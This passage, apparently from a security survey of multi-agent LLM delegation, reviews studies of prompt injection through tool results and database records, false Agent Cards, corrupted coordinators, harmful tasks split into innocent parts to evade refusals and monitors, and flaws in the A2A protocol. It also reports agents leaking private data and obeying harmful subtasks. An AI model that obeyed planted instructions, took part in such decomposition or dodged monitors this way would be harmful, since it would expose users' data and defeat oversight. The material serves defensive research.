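A filter leaves the answers in ordinary language and tries to remove the dangerous parts. Paul and Nandy placed one at every point where a message enters or leaves an agent. It checks each message's structure, uses a small trained model to look for instructions, and limits the message's length. The filter cut the success rate of instructions planted in documents and other tool results from 43% to 9.5%. It added 12 milliseconds per message and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of harmless workflows with 15 messages would trigger at least one false alarm.

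The filter had no measurable effect on attacks sent from one agent to another, which still succeeded 31% of the time when the filter was the only added defence. Digital signatures reduced the success rate to 2.8%, but this result is hard to apply to a corrupted receiver, which still has its own valid key.

Combining signatures, filtering, narrowed permissions and monitoring of message patterns cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, and added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow. These tests used a fixed set of attack texts. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies which found that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than 4.2% of the time.

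### Theft of data held by other receivers

Naik and colleagues studied a coordinator with two receivers, one that searches a company's staff database and one that sends emails. The database has a public part and a private part with social security numbers. The attacker can't read the private part, and the database agent can read it only when working for someone with permission. The attacker therefore plants text in the public part and waits for an authorised person to ask a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in.

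The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer. It then fetches the social security numbers, which it is permitted to do for this user, and returns them to the coordinator with a request to send them to a certain address. The coordinator passes the request to the email agent. Every agent stays within its permissions, so the access controls don't block anything.

Naik and colleagues tested five models on every combination of ten attacks, two versions of each attack, five harmless questions and three database sizes. They ran each combination ten times, which gave 3,000 runs per model. The table shows the average number of questions users would have to ask for one theft to succeed. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

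| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no theft | No theft |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No theft | No theft |

Low success rates can still matter. Naik and colleagues estimate that one success in 500 would lead to a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. This estimate implies that each person asks one question per day.

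In the table, the same arrangement leaked after four questions with one model and never with another. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than Bappy and colleagues argue. They attribute the attacks' success to how a system is built and consider the model's effect marginal. But using a strong model as coordinator isn't enough to prevent theft. When Claude Sonnet 4 coordinated receivers that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a theft took only 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the coordinator didn't recognize it as suspicious. With the roles reversed, no theft occurred in four of the six test settings, and in the other two it took at least 84 questions.

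Claude Sonnet 4 was also vulnerable in a variant without the email agent, where the planted text contained an instruction to copy the private data into the public part of the database. This worked about once in 78 to 500 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that training had made the model guard against suspicious email addresses in particular. Adding a report agent and a calendar agent to the original arrangement made theft easier with some models and harder with others.

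#### The ServiceNow case

A similar attack worked on ServiceNow's commercial software, which companies use to handle internal requests. The software's Now Assist agents can find and call one another. The security company AppOmni describes how its researcher Aaron Costello set up an account that could open support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He put an instruction in a new ticket's description. When an administrator had an agent process that ticket, the agent called a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the conversation. In other tests, his attacks gave an ordinary user administrator rights.

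ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from default settings. By default, agents deployed in the same place form a team, and each can discover the others. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this and clarified its documentation. The case was a demonstration by a researcher, with no known victims. ServiceNow patched a separate flaw in the same product, and CyberScoop reported that the company had no evidence anyone exploited that flaw before the fix.

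AppOmni recommends that a person approve every powerful action and that companies put agents with different duties into separate teams. It gives no figures for how well these measures work, and it sells a tool for monitoring such agents. Requiring approval also reduces the time that delegation saves.

#### Removing detail before the coordinator sees it

Abdelnabi and colleagues place a second filter between the user's records and the user's agent, so that the agent can't give away details it never received. The filter turns a home address into a region or an exact age into "adult", following rules that a model has learned from earlier conversations. It doesn't receive messages from outside agents, so they can't influence what it removes.

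In the travel tests with GPT-5, a hostile outside agent obtained private information in 88.5% of attempts without protection. Removing detail alone lowered this to 29.3%, the fixed result format alone to 20.7%, and both together to 7.8%. The plans didn't get noticeably worse. For the trip, the coordinator can get a similar effect by asking the calendar agent only for free dates. This method doesn't help with passport and payment details, because the booking needs them in full.

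### Winning work through a false identity or capability claim

A hostile owner first has to get the coordinator to choose their agent. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a coordinator can read each candidate's Agent Card before exchanging any messages with the agent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists ten ways to abuse these cards. For example, an owner can invent accuracy figures, advertise skills that the agent lacks, or include instructions for the model that compares the candidates. Owners can sign their cards, but a signed card can still contain false claims.

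To find out how common this is, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation. The reviewers read the cards but didn't test the agents, so they would have judged a believable lie about an agent's skills harmless.

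Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested language models as filters that read a card before the coordinator does. The filtering model has no tools and no memory, so an injection that fools it can't do anything further. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but rejected 45.7% of the harmless cards. When the researchers inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. On a set of entirely artificial malicious cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models, so an owner who relies on such a filter has to test the specific model.

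#### Misleading labels

Coordinators also respond to the name of the model behind a receiver. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each coordinator four subagents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions. They changed the model, quality tier or family displayed for the subagents independently of the models that actually ran them. The 1,890 tasks ran on 16 combinations of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and three programs for running agents.

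The coordinator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when labels truthfully showed whether a subagent came from the coordinator's own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the system's actions, which the risky answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

Mao and colleagues also report that, in runs where another subagent contradicted the risky answer, coordinators still acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases on average. Requiring the coordinator to consult all four subagents didn't solve the problem. When one of them recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

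They tested three defences, only on the model MiniMax M3: hiding the labels, certifying them as genuine, and making the coordinator check the evidence before changing anything. The table shows the score for harm left at the end (higher is worse) and the time per task.

| Program | No defence | Hidden labels | Certified labels | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 (153 s) | 18.1 (270 s) | 24.1 (266 s) | 17.3 (341 s) |
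| OpenClaw | 16.7 (285 s) | 14.4 (287 s) | 16.9 (269 s) | 17.7 (370 s) |
| Pi | 20.6 (132 s) | 22.1 (160 s) | 23.4 (139 s) | 21.6 (187 s) |

Mao and colleagues favour hiding the labels, which improved 20 of the 24 scores they compared, although the harm left at the end increased slightly in two of the three programs. Certified labels increased that harm in all three, probably because certification makes a label more persuasive without making the agent behind it any safer. Registries have the same problem if coordinators treat a verified identity as a sign of good advice.

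Checking first slowed every program and lowered the harm score only in OpenCode, and only slightly. One reason may be that the coordinator often has too little to check against. In OpenClaw, the coordinator received a safer answer in only 20% of tasks. When contradicting evidence did arrive, its timing mattered. In tasks where all four subagents answered, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases if the coordinator corrected course before its first action, and in 56.5% if it did so later. The consultant's coordinator should therefore question a suspicious hotel offer before sending the payment details.

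## What can a corrupted coordinator do to its receivers?

A corrupted coordinator can mislead all its receivers at once, and they have little chance of noticing. It writes every subtask, chooses what background information each receiver gets, and is the only party that sees all the answers. A corrupted hotel agent has to persuade the coordinator before it can affect the flight agent, but a corrupted coordinator can send the flight agent an order directly, with a genuine signature. The coordinator can also use honest receivers for a harmful task by splitting it into parts that each look innocent.

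### The coordinator's powers on the business trip

Suppose an attacker controls the consultant's coordinator.

| Power | Example | Why the receivers don't notice |
|---|---|---|
| False instructions | The calendar agent gets an order to delete other appointments | It normally takes orders from the coordinator |
| Incompatible dates | The flight lands on 3 March, but the hotel booking starts on 10 March | Each booking is valid by itself |
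| Data sent to the wrong receiver | The hotel agent gets the consultant's whole diary | The calendar agent doesn't see where its answers go |
| Exhausted resources | Each receiver gets hundreds of pointless requests | Each sees only its own share of the traffic |
| Suppressed answers | The hotel agent warns that reception closes at 22:00, and the coordinator drops the warning | The hotel agent can't tell what reaches the consultant |
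| False report | The itinerary gives a total of 2,400 dollars when the trip cost 3,400 | No receiver sees the itinerary |

Giving the flight and hotel agents different dates is equivocation, which the agents could expose only by comparing their orders. The false report hides the other attacks from the consultant, because the coordinator can write an itinerary in which the dates match. The fare limit of 1,700 dollars doesn't stop the coordinator either, because it wrote the limit into the subtask and can change it.

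In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested some of these attacks on a simpler system, in which a planner divides the user's request and an executor carries out the parts with tools. The attacks, which included changing travel plans and leaking reservations, mostly succeeded more than 70% of the time. Planting the attacker's instructions at the planner's stage worked more often than planting them at the executor's. The combinations of models that did users' tasks best were also easier to attack, perhaps because they followed the attacker's instructions more competently.

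Experiments seem to have focused less on corrupted coordinators than on corrupted receivers. *Who's the Mole?* (2025), which tested malicious agents in several arrangements, suggests that a system may become highly vulnerable when the attacker is the coordinator, but this is a cautious remark rather than a measured rate. Much recent work studies attacks by receivers instead. For example, *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied receivers that persuade a coordinator to give them work outside their assigned scope.

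The size of the gap is hard to estimate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and how quickly the attack acts. Only 6.3% of the entries concerned slow or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, on their suppliers or on their governance. This is evidence of a general shortage of work on groups of agents, but it doesn't show how that work divides between the two roles.

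The main exception is splitting harmful tasks. Researchers have tested this many times, though they usually describe it as misuse of an AI service rather than as delegation.

### Harmful tasks split into innocent parts

Suppose a burglar controls the coordinator and wants to know when the consultant's home will be empty. The calendar agent supplies the travel dates, the flight agent gives the departure and return times, and the hotel agent's confirmation shows that the trip is going ahead. An honest coordinator would send the same requests, word for word. The harm comes from combining the answers, which the coordinator does out of the receivers' sight.

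A receiver that judges only its own part can't detect this, however capable its model is, because its decision depends on the text it gets. If an honest and a corrupted coordinator send identical text, the receiver will refuse both equally often, so it can't refuse more of the corrupted coordinator's requests without also refusing more honest ones. It can tell the two apart only if the attacker splits the task badly and leaves a trace of the purpose in one of the parts.

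The idea became prominent in 2024. Glukhov and colleagues described formally how permitted answers can add up to forbidden information, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues recount in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). Jones and colleagues showed that a weak model can pass harmless-looking subtasks to a stronger, safety-trained one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the attacker doesn't have to trick the stronger model, because each question really is harmless by itself.

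Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how well this works on agents. They wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records, and had a model split each into about six parts. The agents got the parts one at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones, but any changes to files and databases remained. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they saw them whole. When the tasks were split, these six refused 6% to 17%, even though refusing a single part counted as refusing the whole task. The share of tasks they completed rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%.

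Three models built to detect harmful requests did no better, labelling about 97% of the parts harmless. Most of the split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake. A weak model whose safety training had been removed refused none of the whole tasks but also completed none, which helps explain why an attacker would want strong, honest receivers.

The person giving the harmful task may not have to split it. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful tasks to six models, first as single agents and then as coordinators that could delegate to a receiver running on the same model. The receiver saw only the subtask.

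| Model | Single agent complied in full | Receiver carried out its subtask in full |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

The two columns are only partly comparable. A receiver counts in the second column if it fully completes its subtask, even if the coordinator has already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, so its 36.7% may overstate the harm. DeepSeek passed it on in 65%, so its increase is more convincing. Ying and colleagues also put the coordinators under pressure, such as a deadline, which may explain part of the rise.

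### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real-world attack of this kind. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software used Claude as a coordinator that split each intrusion into technical tasks for Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

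The operators deceived their receivers both by splitting the work and by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences, so the case doesn't show how far splitting alone would have got them. They also had to check their receivers' results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation from its sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims. It could do this because the subagents all ran on its own service. If the group had spread the subtasks over several companies' models, each company would have seen only some of them.

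### Monitoring one conversation

A monitor is a separate program, often another language model, that reads an agent's exchanges and flags harmful ones. It works fairly well when all the parts of a split harmful task appear in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial conversations. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most configurations caught 78% to 96% of the split tasks.

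They were worse at timing. The best one raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only about half the cases. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm. Such an alarm can still stop an attack, but a person who reviews it may find nothing wrong and let the agent continue.

In the trip example, the monitor should watch the coordinator's own conversation, because it contains all three exchanges. The consultant could arrange this, but the booking company could not. The monitor would also read the diary, passport details and payment details, so they could leak from it too. Pramod and colleagues call monitoring a form of surveillance and warn about false alarms. On most models, their monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

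### Monitoring across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a coordinator that spreads its subtasks over separate accounts and presents them as ordinary engineering work. When run in a standard agent program, the coordinator's model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises. When it directed GPT-5.2 subagents that weren't told the aim, it solved 37% to 40% of them. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

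Their defence groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model read the most suspicious ones together. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. It did far better than in the first comparison, perhaps because blocking any one request now counted as catching the attack. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, and both wrongly blocked about 1.5% of harmless conversations. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly block about 15,000 of them daily at that rate.

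In two months of tests, people who knew how the monitor worked could sometimes scatter an attack across several groups by renaming files or changing the vocabulary. Brown and colleagues improved the grouping in response, but they don't regard the problem as solved.

Sun and colleagues proved that such monitoring has a limit. They imagine a defender that sees every request and account and knows exactly what each request is useful for, but not who combines the answers. Honest users ask for the same pieces as the attacker. To stop a task, the defender has to block only one of its pieces, and it picks the one that the fewest honest users need. Let *D* be the number of honest requests for these pieces, added up over all tasks, and *B* the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block on average. If the attacker tries once and its requests look like the honest ones, the lowest success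 rate the defender can force on it is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

For example, suppose 20 honest users need the rarest piece of the burglar's plan. Always blocking that piece stops the burglar but also turns away all 20 users. Blocking it half the time turns away ten on average and lets the burglar succeed half the time. Sun and colleagues collected data on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. In that data, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of the honest requests.

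The defender does much better if honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones. Blocking new accounts then stops a single attempt, while also blocking about 0.8% of honest requests. But if the defender can block no more than 1% of honest requests, attackers who retry succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

None of the ten defences that Sun and colleagues tested reliably stopped the attacks while staying within the study's limits on false blocks. One defence was modelled on the design by Brown and colleagues, and it stopped no attacks when set to stay within those limits. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' own result because the two studies used different traffic. Sun and colleagues deliberately filled theirs with honest requests for the same pieces, while Brown and colleagues used ordinary programming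 and web conversations. Real traffic is probably between the two.

A defender that knew who combined the answers could stop every attack without blocking any honest request. For delegation, this suggests that linking the pairwise sessions of one task would help more than using a better model to read each message. The link has to hold even when a coordinator opens new sessions under new names, which requires identities that are hard or expensive to obtain. Such identities would exclude some honest users and make the others easier to track. In the trip example, the travel agency and the booking company would also learn that they serve the same customer.

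### Hijacked coordinators and coordinators hostile from the start

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concerns chains of agents rather than a single coordinator. It distinguishes agents that are hostile when they join from agents that an attacker takes over during the task. For a coordinator, this distinction affects what the attacker can reach and who can help.

If a poisoned web page hijacks the consultant's coordinator halfway through the booking, the attacker gets access to everything the coordinator holds and can give orders to three receivers that are used to obeying it. But the orders sent before the takeover were legitimate, and any limits the consultant set outside the coordinator still apply. A receiver that doubts an order can also ask the consultant about it.

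A coordinator owned by an attacker is malicious from the start. The owner chooses the receivers, invents a purpose, and confirms any order that a receiver queries. But this coordinator has no access to the consultant's diary and gets only what receivers give to any customer. Its victims are often outsiders, as in the espionage campaign. An honest consultant could also rent a coordinator from a dishonest company. Checking orders with the consultant would then help, but receivers could not trust any earlier order.

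A hijacking can outlast the session. In one run by Mao and colleagues, the coordinator passed a subagent a backup file that contained a planted instruction. The subagent saved the instruction in the system's memory and deleted a file. The instruction was still in memory after a second session. A new coordinator that reads such a memory may be corrupted before it sends its first order.

A monitor that catches hostile users can miss attacks in which the user is honest. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.96 on split tasks, where the user is hostile, but only 0.52 on planted instructions, where the user is honest. When the same monitor judged the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. A monitor for coordinators should therefore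 probably focus on the orders they send.

### Telling receivers the purpose

Receivers could judge their subtasks better if they knew the purpose of the whole task. Most of the agents tested by Kothamasu and colleagues refused about nine in ten harmful tasks when they were shown the whole task, so a truthful statement of purpose would probably stop many attacks. But the coordinator writes what the receivers read, and a corrupted one can lie about the purpose, as the spies did. The consultant could sign a statement of purpose that the coordinator must forward unchanged. This would help against a hijacked coordinator, but not against a hostile owner, who can sign a false statement.

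Telling receivers the purpose of their subtasks would reduce the consultant's privacy. The coordinator deliberately kept the client's name and the total budget from the hotel agent, which might quote a higher price if it knew that $2,500 was available. A vaguer statement, such as "business trip to Lisbon", reveals less but also fits the burglar's requests. Longer subtasks also give an honest receiver more to misunderstand. There seems to be little or no experimental work on how much a stated purpose helps receivers detect a corrupted coordinator, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess.

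### Letting receivers refuse or ask the owner

Refusal by the receivers can work as a last barrier. When Ying and colleagues gave the receivers tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as coordinator delegated 33 of the 49 tasks, and its receivers refused 32 and made no malicious tool calls. However, all 33 subtasks counted as safe because the coordinator had removed the harmful intent, so the receivers either recognised harm that remained or refused harmless work.

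Other agents are much more compliant. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents carried out most requests and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. One handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking.

Making receivers stricter reduces reliability, especially in large groups. If each receiver wrongly refuses 2% of honest subtasks, independently of the others, a trip with four subtasks has at least one refusal about 8% of the time. With 100 subtasks, this rises to 87%. A refusal can also come at a bad moment, such as after the coordinator has paid for a flight that can't be refunded.

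A gentler option is to ask the owner. Before booking, the hotel agent could send the consultant the dates and price, and the consultant would see that the stay begins a week after the flight lands. This works even when the order looks ordinary to the hotel agent. It doesn't help against a hostile owner, and like any approval step, it takes time. A consultant who gets a question about every step may start approving them without reading.

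The question also has to reach the consultant without passing through the coordinator. In A2A, a receiver's question goes to the client, here the coordinator, and a corrupted coordinator can answer it in the consultant's name. A separate channel avoids this, but then the travel agency and the booking company both need the consultant's contact details, and a dishonest receiver could use them to send the consultant fraudulent requests.

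## Which properties must a one-to-many session preserve?

A one-to-many session should preserve eight properties: authentication, confidentiality, message integrity and order, authorisation, limits on the whole session, consistency of shared facts, attribution, and orderly completion. Most current protocols protect each pairwise session separately, which isn't enough. When a coordinator books a trip through several agents, for example, every pairwise session can be secure and the trip can still go over budget, have conflicting dates, or end up with a flight but no hotel room.

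### The eight properties

| Property | Definition | Failure on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Each agent knows which agent, and which owner, it is dealing with | An impostor answers in place of the hotel agent and collects the payment details |
| Confidentiality | Only agents that need a piece of data for their subtask can read it, which excludes outsiders and also other receivers | The hotel agent gets the passport number |
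| Integrity and order | An agent acts on each message as the sender wrote it, only once, and in the order of sending | The hotel agent gets the same order twice and books two rooms |
| Authorisation | An agent does only what the owner has permitted for this task | The calendar agent deletes an appointment, although the consultant permitted only new entries |
| Limits on the whole session | The total over all pairwise sessions stays within the owner's limit | The flight costs 1,620 dollars and the room 1,100, which is 220 over the budget |
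| Consistency of shared facts | The final orders to different receivers agree wherever they depend on the same fact | The flight lands on 3 March, and the diary shows it on 4 March |
| Attribution | Evidence that an outsider can check ties each message to an agent and its owner | The room is for the wrong week, and the coordinator and the hotel agent blame each other |
| Orderly completion | The session ends with all the bookings or none, and no permission outlasts it | The consultant has paid for a seat, but the last room has gone |

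Encryption alone doesn't ensure confidentiality, because the coordinator can still forward the diary to the hotel agent. Consistency applies only to the final orders, because a coordinator may revise its plan along the way, as it did when it gave the hotel agent a late arrival time and then an early one.

Repeated messages cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose the connection fails just after the coordinator requests the room. If the coordinator sends the request again, the hotel agent may book two rooms, but if it doesn't, there may be no booking. The usual solution is to give each request an identifier and have the receiver ignore repeats, but the A2A Protocol specification makes this optional. The specification does require agents to deliver updates on a task in the order they generated them. This rule covers one task at one agent, so it doesn't set an order between the flight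 and hotel bookings.

### Why secure pairwise sessions are not enough

Suppose all three connections are encrypted, every agent is genuine and every order has a valid signature. The coordinator gives the flight agent a limit of 1,700 dollars and the hotel agent a limit of 1,100. Each receiver *i* can check that its own cost *cᵢ* stays within its limit *bᵢ*. The consultant needs something else, namely

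*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the total budget of 2,500 dollars. The separate checks guarantee this only if the separate limits add up to no more than *B* and the coordinator can't open further sessions. Here the limits add up to 2,800.

The consultant could instead set fixed limits of 1,700 dollars for the flight and 800 for the hotel. But then the flight agent would reject a fare of 1,750 dollars even if the room cost only 700 and the whole trip 2,450. A coordinator that contacts a second hotel agent might also get a second limit of 800 dollars.

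Similarly, receivers can detect conflicting dates only by comparing their orders. But if every receiver saw every order, the hotel agent would also learn the fare and the passport details. To preserve both consistency and confidentiality, a protocol has to let receivers compare some facts without revealing the rest.

### Completing all the bookings or none

Database designers had to solve a similar problem when one transaction changed records on several machines. Their standard solution is two-phase commit. On the trip, it would work like this:

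1. The coordinator asks the flight agent and the hotel agent to prepare. Each either reserves the seat or room and votes yes, or votes no.
2. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to go ahead and tells both to complete the booking. If one votes no or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator tells both to release their reservations.

An agent that has voted yes can't back out alone. If the coordinator crashes before it announces the decision, both agents have to keep their reservations until they learn the outcome. A travel agency is unlikely to hold a seat indefinitely for a stranger, so reservations would probably expire. One could then expire while the other booking goes through, which the protocol should prevent.

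Two-phase commit can handle agents that crash, but it doesn't protect against agents that lie. A corrupted hotel agent can vote yes without reserving a room. A corrupted coordinator can tell the flight agent to complete and the hotel agent to release, and both will obey, as the protocol requires. It can also tie up rooms by asking many hotel agents to prepare without intending to book. Byzantine agreement protocols can tolerate some lying participants, but they need more messages and work only if enough participants are honest.

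The alternative is to book one item at a time and reverse the earlier bookings if a later one fails. Database researchers call each reversal a compensating action and the whole sequence a saga. This suits separate businesses better because none has to hold stock for another. But a reversal may be incomplete. If the travel agency charges 200 dollars for cancelling, the consultant loses that money, and the agency has already seen the passport details. The coordinator should therefore book a room with free cancellation first and a non-refundable flight last.

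Compensation also depends on the coordinator honestly ordering the cancellation and the travel agency honestly paying the refund. A2A helps only a little, since its cancel request may fail and can't reverse a completed task. To undo a finished booking, the coordinator has to start a new task, and the agent has to offer cancellations as a service.

### Stating security formally

Researchers can test a protocol's rules with model checking. They describe the system as a set of states and the actions that move it between them, and they write an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. A program then explores the states. If it finds one that breaks the invariant, it prints the steps that led there.

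For the trip, a state could be the amounts spent on the flight and the hotel. The system starts at (0, 0), and the invariant is that their sum is at most 2,500. With limits of 1,700 and 1,100, the program can find the path (0, 0) → (1,620, 0) → (1,620, 1,100), which ends at a total of 2,720 dollars.

A session that waits forever for an answer may never enter a forbidden state, so researchers need a condition other than an invariant to require that the session eventually ends. Model checkers usually explore only a small version of the system. Finding a path to a forbidden state is good evidence of a flaw, but finding no such path with three agents doesn't prove that a hundred agents are safe.

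Universal composability is a more demanding method that compares the protocol with an ideal version in which a fully trusted party does the work. For the trip, this party would be an incorruptible travel desk that receives all orders in private, rejects any order that would take the total above 2,500 dollars and tells each agent only what it needs to know. The real protocol has only agents that exchange messages. It is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, some attacker on the ideal version could achieve the same effect, so that no outside observer can tell the two versions apart. This observer chooses the agents' inputs, sees their outputs and can communicate with the attacker throughout. Since no attacker can exceed the budget at the travel desk, none can do so in a secure real protocol, except with negligible probability.

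The observer may run other protocols at the same time, so the guarantee still holds when the protocol becomes part of a larger system. But this doesn't add guarantees that the ideal version lacked. Three pairwise sessions that each meet the definition behave together like three ideal private channels, which don't track total spending against a budget. The designer has to make tracking the total part of the trusted party's job, which is roughly the approach Avizheh and colleagues take in *MAGIQ*. The travel desk then enforces the budget, but it still can't tell whether the room in an offer exists.

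### Flaws in protocol specifications

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used model checking to test five protocols against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. The protocols included A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. Testing every protocol against every principle would make 55 checks, but Zheng and Zhang mention only seven checked principles for one protocol, so the failure rate may be higher than 33 in 55.

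Many of the violations come from rules that the protocols leave out. A2A, for example, doesn't limit which permissions an agent may pass on, and it doesn't require the user's consent or a log. The MCP specification does require servers to remove dangerous content from tool results, but the official software development kit didn't do this when Zheng and Zhang examined it.

Some of the formal conditions are weaker than the principles they formalize. The program checks that a log is complete only by comparing the number of entries with the number of messages, so a log of meaningless entries would pass. None of the 11 principles limits totals across receivers, such as spending, so a protocol could satisfy all of them and still let the coordinator overspend. The principles also don't require receivers to get compatible facts or several bookings to succeed together.

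Zheng and Zhang study combinations of different protocols, but not combinations of several sessions. Suppose the coordinator reads a hotel's web page through MCP and instructs the calendar agent through A2A. Text planted on the page could then lead the coordinator to request the whole diary, and a check of either protocol alone would miss the connection. In five models of such combinations, 20 of 21 conditions failed. The models were small (the basic ones had two or three agents), and Zheng and Zhang call these findings preliminary. They also give no version number for A2A, so it's hard to tell how many of their objections still apply.

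#### Flaws in A2A 1.0

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined A2A version 1.0.0 in more depth. They had language models turn the specification into 929 separate statements, then into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They looked only for attacks that work when everyone follows every rule and uses every optional protection. The language models proposed 17 flaws, and an automatic check removed one. The researchers confirmed 11 of the remaining 16, rejected four and found one duplicate. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's flaws, so it's unclear how many this method missed.

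One confirmed flaw concerns the context identifier, which links the tasks in a conversation with one agent. If another customer of the hotel agent learns the consultant's identifier, that customer could start a task in the same context. The hotel agent might then reveal the consultant's arrival time, or treat something the other customer wrote as part of the consultant's request.

The current specification only partly supports this finding. It lets a client start a new task in an existing context and has no explicit rule about who owns a context. But it also requires authorisation checks on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. Lotfi and colleagues read these checks as covering tasks but not contexts. Under either reading, a careful developer would probably turn the other customer away, but a less careful one might not notice the problem.

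The official software has had this problem too. A contributor, amit-raut, reported in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that version 0.3.25 of the Python kit accepted context identifiers without checking who owned them. The proposed fix was still open in May 2026. Version 1.1.0 of the Java kit lets developers control each user's access to tasks, according to WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026). That control may not establish who owns a context.

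Another flaw is that A2A identifies only the immediate sender, even when a receiver delegates further. Suppose the hotel agent passes the booking to a payment agent, which asks for permission to charge a card. The request travels back through the hotel agent and the coordinator, and the consultant can't tell who made it. A corrupted hotel agent could also keep and reuse any credentials that pass through it.

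Ghumare describes two rules that reduce this risk. Credentials should travel over a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, and an agent may not assume that a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages on the same task. But neither rule lets the consultant identify which agent is asking.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original requester and every agent in the chain. In their formal models, adding this record removed the flaw, and so did adding an owner to each context. They are working with A2A's technical steering committee on both problems.

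Two of the other flaws concern orderly completion. The specification doesn't limit how long a task can wait for information, so the hotel agent could leave the coordinator waiting indefinitely. Agents that delegate to one another in a circle can also end up all waiting for each other.

### Effects on running systems

A flaw in a specification doesn't always spoil the task, because a later agent may notice that something is wrong. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measured how often a flaw does spoil the task. They wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that in one of them an agent with ordinary permissions manipulated something it controlled, such as the description of its services.

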